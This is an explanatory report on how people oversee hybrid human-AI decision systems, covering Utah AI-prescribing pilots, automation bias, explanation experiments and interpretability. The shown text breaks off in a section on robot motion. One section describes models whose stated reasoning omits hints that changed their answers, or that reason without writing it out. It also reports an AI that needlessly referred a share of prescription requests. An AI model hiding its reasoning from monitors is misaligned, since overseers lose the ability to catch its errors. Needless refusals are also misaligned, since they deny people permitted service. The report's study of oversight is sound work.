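# Human Oversight of Hybrid Human-AI Decision Systems: Interpretability, Predictability and Fit with Human Intention

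## Who does what in a hybrid decision system

A hybrid decision system consists of people and at least one AI system that jointly produce a decision, together with the rules that divide the work between them. Medicine, finance, law and social networks all use such systems. A large social network receives far more messages than its moderators could read, so software flags those that look like hate speech or a sign of self-harm, and moderators rule on the flagged messages. The people are there partly because the software makes mistakes. Human oversight means noticing and correcting those mistakes, and how well people can do this depends heavily on which part of the decision the rules assign to them.

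*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computer science literature, defines a hybrid system by its task, the human and machine agents involved, the steps each takes, and their joint behaviour. Joint behaviour matters because two hospitals with the same software and equally good doctors can still have different systems, if doctors at one read the scan before seeing the software's answer and doctors at the other read it afterwards.

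### The people involved

The operator is the person who uses the AI system to do the task. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the system's errors and harms. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and decides what powers, time and duties the overseer gets. The affected person is whoever the decision is about, such as a patient, a borrower or the author of a deleted post.

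One person often holds two of these roles. A radiologist who reads scans with the help of software is both operator and overseer. In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, the patient is the operator, the company Nolla Health is the deployer, and physicians are the overseers. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their own faces with Nolla's app, and its AI picks one of eight acne medicines and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Physicians check the prescriptions on a schedule that loosens as the pilot grows.

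The law attaches duties to some of these roles. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, explains that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Blame is harder to assign. Each Nolla prescription, for example, carries a clinician's name although no clinician writes it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes this danger using researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which means a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

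### Five ways to divide a decision

The AI has the smallest role when it only gives advice. OpenEvidence, for example, gives evidence-based answers to clinicians' questions at the point of care, but the clinician makes the decision and can ignore the answer. A presentation by Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, lists OpenEvidence among the benefits already available to clinicians. An AI can also give advice without being asked. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes skeptical learning, in which the person makes every decision and the model flags only those that look doubtful.

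Under approval, the AI proposes a decision and nothing happens until a person agrees. Another Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew existing prescriptions, started this way. In its first phase a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Amazon reportedly has a similar rule for its programmers: junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Punzi and colleagues write the approver's job as a function:

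$$\rho_H : \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y}_M \times \mathcal{Z} \to \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible cases, $\mathcal{Y}_M$ the set of outputs the machine can give, and $\mathcal{Z}$ the person's own expertise. The overseer considers a case, an output and what they know, then answers yes or no. The most general version of the formula has a fourth input, the model itself, but Punzi and colleagues drop it for many settings because the overseer often cannot look inside the model or does not try. A veto is the same function with a different default, in which the output takes effect unless the person rejects it in time. This difference matters for a busy overseer because any case they don't read goes through.

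Under referral, the AI decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to refill a normally eligible prescription through Doctronic, which refused and gave the reporter a video call with a doctor instead. Computer scientists call the trained version "learning to defer", in which the model hands over the cases it is most uncertain about.

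Doctronic's first five months give some idea of how well such a rule works. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI referred 28% of requests to a physician and proposed a renewal for the other 72%. Physicians judged 31% of the referrals overcautious and wanted more information before 9% of the proposed renewals. So of every 100 requests, the AI referred about nine needlessly, and acting alone it would have renewed six or seven for which a physician wanted more information. The state could count those six or seven only because physicians were still reviewing every request, and most such cases would go unnoticed once the AI renews prescriptions alone.

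A person who monitors lets the system run and steps in when something goes wrong. Unlike an approver, who is prompted for each decision, a monitor has to notice unprompted that there is a decision to make. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recounts how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who were monitoring its automated navigation system, failed to intervene when the system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

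Finally, a person can audit a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. Once Nolla's pilot has passed its first 500 patients, a physician will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Doctronic's plan also ends with a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. An audit comes too late to stop a bad prescription, but it can find faults that repeat. A random 10% sample has a 10% chance of including a one-off error. If a fault affects 20 prescriptions, the sample has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of including at least one of them, though the physician still has to recognise the fault.

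Real systems mix these arrangements and change the mix over time. At Nolla, physicians approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review them weekly after the fact for the next 400, and then move to the monthly sample. Patients who do not improve are referred to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. So an assurance that a system has "a human in the loop" could mean almost any of these arrangements.

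### From Fitts's list to the ironies of automation

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than machine learning. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included 11 statements about what each does better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies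 that each task should go to whoever does it better.

Some of the entries are out of date, since computers now handle long-term storage and software that reads scans perceives patterns. Fitts and his co-authors partly expected this, and wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Dekker and Woods raise a deeper objection. They argue that the list rests on a "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over one task and leave the person's other work unchanged. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of what organisations automate, because organisations do tend to automate whatever machines do better. These views can both be right, since the list may predict quite well which tasks machines will get and still be a poor guide to whether a person can do the remaining work.

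Fitts's list assigns each whole task to either a human or a machine. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank instead proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, to counter the common idea that a system is either automated or not. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though its inventors had never intended it to. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then split the scale into four, so that a system can have a different level of automation for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the Nolla pilot, the app performs the first three functions from the first patient on: it gathers the images, scores the acne and picks the treatment. After patient 100 it also performs the fourth, carrying out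 the decision without waiting for a physician.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined the work that automation leaves to human operators, with process plants and flight decks in mind. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they know how to automate. The operators are then left mostly to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people unfit for these very tasks.

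When an operator has to take over manual control of a plant from an automated system, something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But manual skills fade without use, and even an experienced operator may have lost them after a long time spent monitoring. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an emergency does not allow that time.

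Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. If the organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions, and Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

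Some of these points don't apply to every AI system. The half-hour limit fits someone monitoring a system on the night shift better than a physician who approves one prescription after another, but the arguments about skill and standards apply to both.

### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers first described it in aviation, and experiments have since measured it in medicine. It leads to two types of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinicians. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

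Automation bias is a disposition, while overreliance and underreliance describe what happens in particular cases. Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the terms this way, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but this is compliance rather than appropriate reliance. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called the same failings "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Lee and See give an example of disuse in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

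To tell these apart in practice, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the method. The person decides, sees the AI's answer, and decides again. If the person was right and the AI wrong, switching counts as overreliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, refusing to switch counts as underreliance. Utah's figures cannot support this analysis. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of proposed renewals, but they were reviewing a recommendation that the AI had already made, so the figure could reflect good recommendations, deferential doctors or some of each. (They did dispute nearly a third of the referrals, so they were not agreeing with everything.)

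### An invented example: 1,000 head scans

In this invented example, a hospital runs an AI tool over 1,000 head scans to look for bleeding in the brain. The tool flags 90 of the 100 scans that show a bleed and 45 of the 900 that don't.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies 945 of 1,000 scans correctly. Catching its 55 errors involves two jobs for the radiologist, checking the flagged scans for false alarms and searching the unflagged ones for missed bleeds, and someone could be excellent at the first and very bad at the second. Of the 135 flagged scans, 45 (a third) are false alarms. Of the 865 unflagged scans, only 10 (1.2%) contain a bleed. If each scan takes two minutes to read, a radiologist who checks the flags finishes in four and a half hours and meets a false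 alarm every six minutes on average. A radiologist who searches the unflagged scans needs almost 29 hours and finds a missed bleed about every three hours, assuming she overlooks none.

The missing flag also changes what she expects to see. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an AI alert as evidence that the patient is safe, whatever the AI's actual miss rate. Some reassurance is justified here, because the chance of a bleed drops from 10% to 1.2% when there is no flag. But a radiologist who treats that 1.2% as zero will send ten people home with a bleed.

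The proportions also depend on how common bleeds are among the scans. In a clinic where only 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, the same tool, with the same hit rate (90%) and false alarm rate (5%), would flag nine real bleeds and about 50 healthy scans, so roughly 85% of its flags would be false. Parasuraman and Riley identified this as a common cause of disuse. Designers set an alarm without considering how rare the condition is, and people stop heeding it as false alarms accumulate.

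The arrangement determines who, if anyone, sees the ten missed bleeds. If the radiologist only approves or rejects flags, nobody sees them. If the hospital audits a random 10% of the unflagged scans, it will check about 87 and find one missed bleed on average. If the tool only advises and the radiologist reads every scan, she has a chance to catch all ten, but the hospital saves no reading time.

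It would help her to know why the tool flagged a given scan. A box drawn around a bright patch shows her where to look, but not whether the tool responded to blood or to some quirk of the emergency department's scanner. It would help even more to be able to predict where the tool fails. If it mostly misses thin bleeds right beside the skull, she can check only that strip on every unflagged scan; if the misses are scattered, she is back to 29 hours of reading. She would also want to know whether the tool does what the hospital bought it to do, which is to get urgent patients treated sooner. A tool trained to find any blood will flag a small old bleed that needs no treatment as readily as a fresh, life-threatening one, and the table counts both as correct.

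## What it means for a decision to be interpretable

The radiologist and an engineer at the company that makes the tool might both ask why it flagged a scan, but they would need different answers. The radiologist wants to know whether the tool responded to blood, while the engineer wants to know which training images caused it to respond to one scanner's noise. An answer about training images would not help a doctor with a queue of patients.

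Interpretability is therefore the degree to which a given person can understand why a system produced an output, well enough for a given task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody can measure it directly. Researchers can change how they present a model, for example by showing or hiding its formula, and measure how well people perform tasks such as predicting its output or catching its mistakes. People can get better at one of these tasks and worse at the other.

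### Simulating, inspecting, explaining and checking

Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers used "interpretability" for several different properties. The simplest is that a person can simulate the model, which means working out its output from its inputs. A person can do this with a checklist that adds one point per risk factor. Being able to inspect a model's formula, code or internal numbers does not guarantee that a person can simulate it. Anyone can download an open-weight language model and look at its billions of parameters, but nobody can work out its next word by reading them.

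Most people who use AI get an explanation that the model, or a second program, generates after the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, judges such explanations by their plausibility (people find them coherent and understandable), utility (they help people do what they are trying to do) and faithfulness (they identify what actually produced the output).

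Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation cites her low income. The explanation is plausible because her income is low, but unfaithful because that isn't why the model rejected her. It would wrongly reassure a supervisor looking for discrimination. The supervisor could test it by raising the income figure, leaving the postcode unchanged and seeing whether the model still rejects her.

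Some methods build explanations out of this kind of test. A highlight explanation marks the words in a text that mattered most to the model's answer. One way to find them is to delete each word in turn and record how far the model's probability for its answer falls:

$$a_i = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x$ is the text, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, $x_{\setminus i}$ the text without word $i$, and $a_i$ the importance of that word. Sun points out that scores for single words miss interactions, as when a name matters because it appears in both a claim and the evidence for it. The method can also miss a decisive fact if the document states it twice. Deleting a word from either copy may change nothing, so both copies get scores near zero.

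Even a faithful explanation has to leave things out to be short enough to read, and the reader can't see what it omits. Tim Miller, who reviewed social science research on explanation, argued that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect a few selected causes instead of a complete list.

Verifiability is the ease with which a person can check that an output is right, whether or not they understand how it arose. A customer can check a new key by turning it in the lock and need not know how the locksmith cut it. (Legibility, the degree to which a system's behaviour reveals its goal, is a separate property.)

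### A rule anyone can follow and a proof few had read

One of the models that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built estimates the price of a New York flat from its floor area and number of bathrooms. It multiplies each number by a fixed amount and adds the results. Anyone with a calculator can simulate it, and the formula is a faithful explanation of every price it produces. But it prices flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms far too high. Knowing the formula doesn't help anyone check whether a price is right, because they would need to know the market or wait for the sale.

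The opposite case dates from October 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundational assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables, is met. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis held that the time must grow exponentially, meaning that for some constant $\delta > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest cases. The models found algorithms that need fewer steps than this bound, however small $\delta$ is.

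Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI confirmed its proof in Lean a day after the model found it. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it by fixed logical rules. The proof had therefore passed a formal check before any outside expert had worked through it. Anyone relying on that check still has to trust Lean and read the theorem's statement to make sure it means what they think it means. Reading the statement matters here because, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but the check does not cover the stronger one.

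The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Russell Impagliazzo, one of the computer scientists who formulated the hypothesis, would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain their thinking. The certificate is enough for someone who only has to accept or reject the theorem, but Daniel Lokshtanov has to understand the new method to know whether it also speeds up the problems he works on. He estimates in NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. Some of that understanding came quickly. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

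A decision that is easy to understand can still be wrong. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof that people find hard to understand, but most overseers have no comparable tool. No program can certify that a scan shows a bleed or that a borrower will repay.

### Does understanding a model help people catch its errors?

Without a certificate, people hope that explanations will let the overseer accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. They reason that an explanation lets the overseer understand how the system reached its output, and that anyone who understands this can tell whether the output is right.

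Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats, most of them with help from a model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its formula or only its result. The researchers chose flats for which all versions gave the same price, so only the presentation differed. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

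People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so showing how a model works helps people understand it, at least when the model is very simple. But on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than the participants, those who saw the simple formula did not follow the model significantly more closely than other participants did. On the two flats with too many bathrooms, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's inflated price than people who saw none.

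Participants who saw the formula probably did worse because they were busy with it and paid less attention to the flat. To catch the model's error, they had to notice something about the flat that was not in the formula. In later experiments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out that a flat had an unusual layout. People also corrected the model better when they made their own estimate before seeing it.

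This study used a small linear model and lay participants. Language models produce explanations in fluent prose, which might be better at helping people find errors or might only be more persuasive.

### Language-model explanations when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Three experiments measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers from an AI, with and without explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates received science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75% of the time. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren,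 Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's fact-checking verdict or do more research, with source documents one click away.

| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| | The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| | A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
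| | An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 |
| | An explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 |
| Warren and colleagues | No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| | Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| | Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

If explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, they would widen the gap between how often people accept each. The gap barely changes for fact-checkers, and Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference in how their explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice. Their participants did make better decisions overall with explanations, by about three percentage points, but this was because the AI was right about three quarters of the cars. Acceptance rose by 4.7 points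 when the advice was right and by 2.3 points when it was wrong, and the second change was too small to rule out chance. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, the same shifts would have made decisions slightly worse.

The results of the exam experiment look more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. People who saw a model's full reasoning trace, the text it writes before it answers, accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy (60.4%) matched that of people who saw arguments on both sides. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces raise acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. With 25 people per condition, each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference of four or even seven points could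 easily be chance. The two-sided arguments are promising, but this evidence is too weak to show that they reduce acceptance of wrong answers.

The same experiment casts doubt on whether explanations give understanding at all. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often to the one-sided arguments (83.0%, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces). But a different model had written those arguments after the fact and had played no part in producing the answers, so the arguments could have matched the AI's reasoning only by luck.

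Other results support the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted students' grades or adults' incomes with an AI's help. Neutrally worded explanations made them follow the AI more often but did not make their predictions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered before and after reading an explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest effect.

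Real understanding may not change decisions either. Marusich and colleagues cite 2025 work by David Martens and others, who turned technical explanations into stories. Readers understood the model's reasoning much better, but were no more or less likely to agree with it.

Giving people more detail can also backfire. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, some of the car buyers saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, along with the AI's overall advice. They trusted the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not. Across all cars, people who saw the separate verdicts overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who did not.

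### Explanations that make checking cheap

The main reply to these results is that the explanations were of the wrong kind. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that overreliance often reflects a sensible weighing of costs and benefits. Simplified, checking an output is worth the effort when

$$q \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $d$ the chance that checking would reveal the error, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong output, and $c$ the cost of checking. A persuasive argument lowers the overseer's estimate of $q$ and leaves the other terms alone, so the overseer checks less. An explanation that points to a decisive piece of evidence lowers $c$ and raises $d$.

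Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues fits this view, since participants named the source documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But explanations reduced the share of people who opened all of those documents, from 83% to between 55% and 57%.

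Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, directly compared evidence and explanation. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them, reaches a verdict and gives a confidence score. They showed different parts of its output to different groups of people, who judged sentences written by Google's Gemini. The comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, and it was right about only 60.5% of these.

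People did best when they saw only search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, they were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for people without help. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, against 61.5%, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help where it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Another group saw two AI-written arguments side by side, one for each verdict. This neither helped nor hurt, which is a reason not to expect much from the two-sided arguments in the exam experiment.

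Jain and colleagues also combined the judgments, keeping the AI's verdict where it was confident and otherwise using a majority vote of people who had evidence. The combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, against 87.7% for the AI alone. This is an instance of complementarity, in which people and AI together decide better than either does alone.

In a later round, the participants had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them, and the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than working alone. The quotations may have helped earlier by making up for poor searching, which would matter less once the participants searched well.

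The most realistic test so far comes from the courts. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who never responded to the case, often a person with an unpaid debt. Debt case files at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County average 55 pages, and staff have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented them.

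They then built an assistant that indicates whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passage it relied on, highlighted in the original filing. Of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without and took about a quarter less time. On one requirement, which concerns the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, they made 62% fewer errors. The largest time savings came mostly on requirements where students would otherwise have to search many pages for a particular fact that the quotation shows them directly.

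This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that its citations did. Every student who saw recommendations also saw citations, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements tested, so students would have improved by simply following it. With ten minutes per case, the students who saw its recommendations did catch most of its mistakes. They scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though differences that small may be due to chance.

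Citations make it easy to check what the AI found, but they do little to reveal what it missed. A quotation can prove that a filing contains a date of last payment without ruling out a different date on page 40. A person who finds every quotation accurate may also feel less need to look further.

### Why a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful

A reasoning trace may not accurately record how a model reached its answer, even though it seems better than an after-the-fact explanation because the model writes it before answering. The trace is itself an output of the model. A language model produces each word by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of computation, and the step that settles the answer may never appear in words. Developers train models to reach correct answers and to write text that people like, and neither goal requires the text to describe the computation accurately.

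In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions with the answer options reordered so that the correct one was always (A). The models were then more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and they wrote reasonable-sounding arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

The trace of a newer reasoning model influences its answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input, but the trace can still omit something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An overseer reading the other traces would have seen an argument about the subject and no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

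These conditions may have made it easy for a trace to be unfaithful, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas a long calculation may force it to write out the intermediate steps. It was reasonable to take comfort from this difference in 2025, but it is becoming less so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people who read it are less able to spot problems.

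Most users don't see the trace in any case. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary. Even a perfect summary is no more faithful than the trace it summarizes.

Stated reasoning is still useful. If a trace contains an arithmetic slip or a plan to cheat, the overseer has learned something important. But a trace with no visible problems is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

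### Reading a model's internal activity

The alternative is to look inside the model. Researchers with access to its weights can record its activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons take on as it processes a text. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the simplest method, the linear probe. Take a toy model with three neurons. Researchers feed it many texts about cats and average the activations, which gives, say, $v = (0.8, 0, 0.35)$. These numbers define a direction. When the model processes a new text with activations $h$, the researchers compute

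$$v \cdot h = 0.8h_1 + 0.35h_3$$

and a high value suggests that the model is representing cats. The same approach could in principle produce a detector for deception, if researchers can collect clear examples of it.

Probes can detect only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. Interpretability researchers wanted to go further and break a whole model down into parts they could understand. They had hoped to find one neuron per concept, but each neuron seemed to mix many concepts. In 2023 they began to map concepts to combinations of neurons, with early success on very small models. By 2025 much of the optimism had faded, because different teams got different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to represent God might respond to any vaguely religious text.

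Researchers still disagree about how hard AI models are to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this finding important but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved.

Two of the leading teams have meanwhile adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could make measurable progress on. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026, and the team there now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

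Part of that work is translating a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own activations, using a method called natural language autoencoders, and has found content inside the model that does not appear in its output. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its models in production, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

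Translated activations raise the problem of faithfulness again, because the translation is also text produced by a model and may read well but be wrong. Unlike someone reading a trace, though, researchers can intervene. If the translation mentions a professor's hint, they can suppress the corresponding activity and see whether the answer changes. This requires access to the model's internals and specialist skill. A hospital that uses a company's model over the internet has neither, so its radiologist has to rely on what the company chooses to share.

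## What it means for a system's actions to be predictable

An overseer who cannot look inside a system can still watch what it does. Take the manager of an office floor who is responsible for a delivery robot. When it sets off down a corridor, she may wonder whether it is working normally, what it has gone to fetch and which way it will turn at the end. Researchers have a separate word for each of these. Behaviour is explicable to the degree that it matches what the observer expected, legible to the degree that it reveals the system's goal, and predictable to the degree that the observer can foresee the next actions. (Foreseeing a system's mistakes is another matter. A robot that takes the same route every day may still bring the wrong coffee.)

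### Inferring a goal from a movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that moving a robot as people expect can conflict with making its goal clear. Roboticists had often assumed that expected motion also made the goal clear. For example, a robot arm might be reaching for the right-hand bottle of two that stand close together. Anyone who knows the target will expect the arm to reach straight for it. But someone who doesn't know the target learns little from the first half of a straight reach, because it would look much the same for either bottle. If the arm first swings out to the right, the target is obvious early on, though few people would have expected that path.

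Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics behind this. They assume that people expect efficient movement, so they give every path a cost that rises with unnecessary motion. For each possible goal $G$, an observer who has seen part of a path can then work out how large a detour it would be:

$$d_G = C + V_G(\text{now}) - V_G(\text{start})$$

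Here $C$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(\text{now})$ the cost of the cheapest way to get from the current position to $G$, and $V_G(\text{start})$ the cost of the cheapest complete path to $G$. The larger the detour, the less likely the goal:

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto e^{-d_G}\,P(G)$$

$P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. A path's legibility score is the average probability the observer assigns to the true goal along the path, with earlier moments weighted more heavily.

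Under this formula, only the difference between the detours matters. Suppose the arm has wandered so far that its path would be a detour of 10 units to the right bottle and 15 to the left one. The formula makes the right bottle $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the left one, although nobody would reach for either bottle like that. A program that maximises the score can therefore bend the path further and further, but real observers would eventually decide that the robot had broken down or was doing something else.

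Dragan and Srinivasa dealt with this by capping the cost of the path. They tested seven caps on 297 people, who watched a video of a moving dot and stopped it when they knew the dot's target. Legibility rose as the cap was loosened to 40, but did not rise beyond that. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the path with the loosest cap, 320, were less confident about the target than those who saw the path capped at 40, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

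*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), by Jaime Fisac and colleagues, applies similar ideas to sequences of tasks. Someone who is cooking with a robot may know what the dish is but not the order in which the robot will cut the vegetables. The robot's program chooses the first $t$ actions so as to maximise

$$P(a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \ldots, a_t)$$

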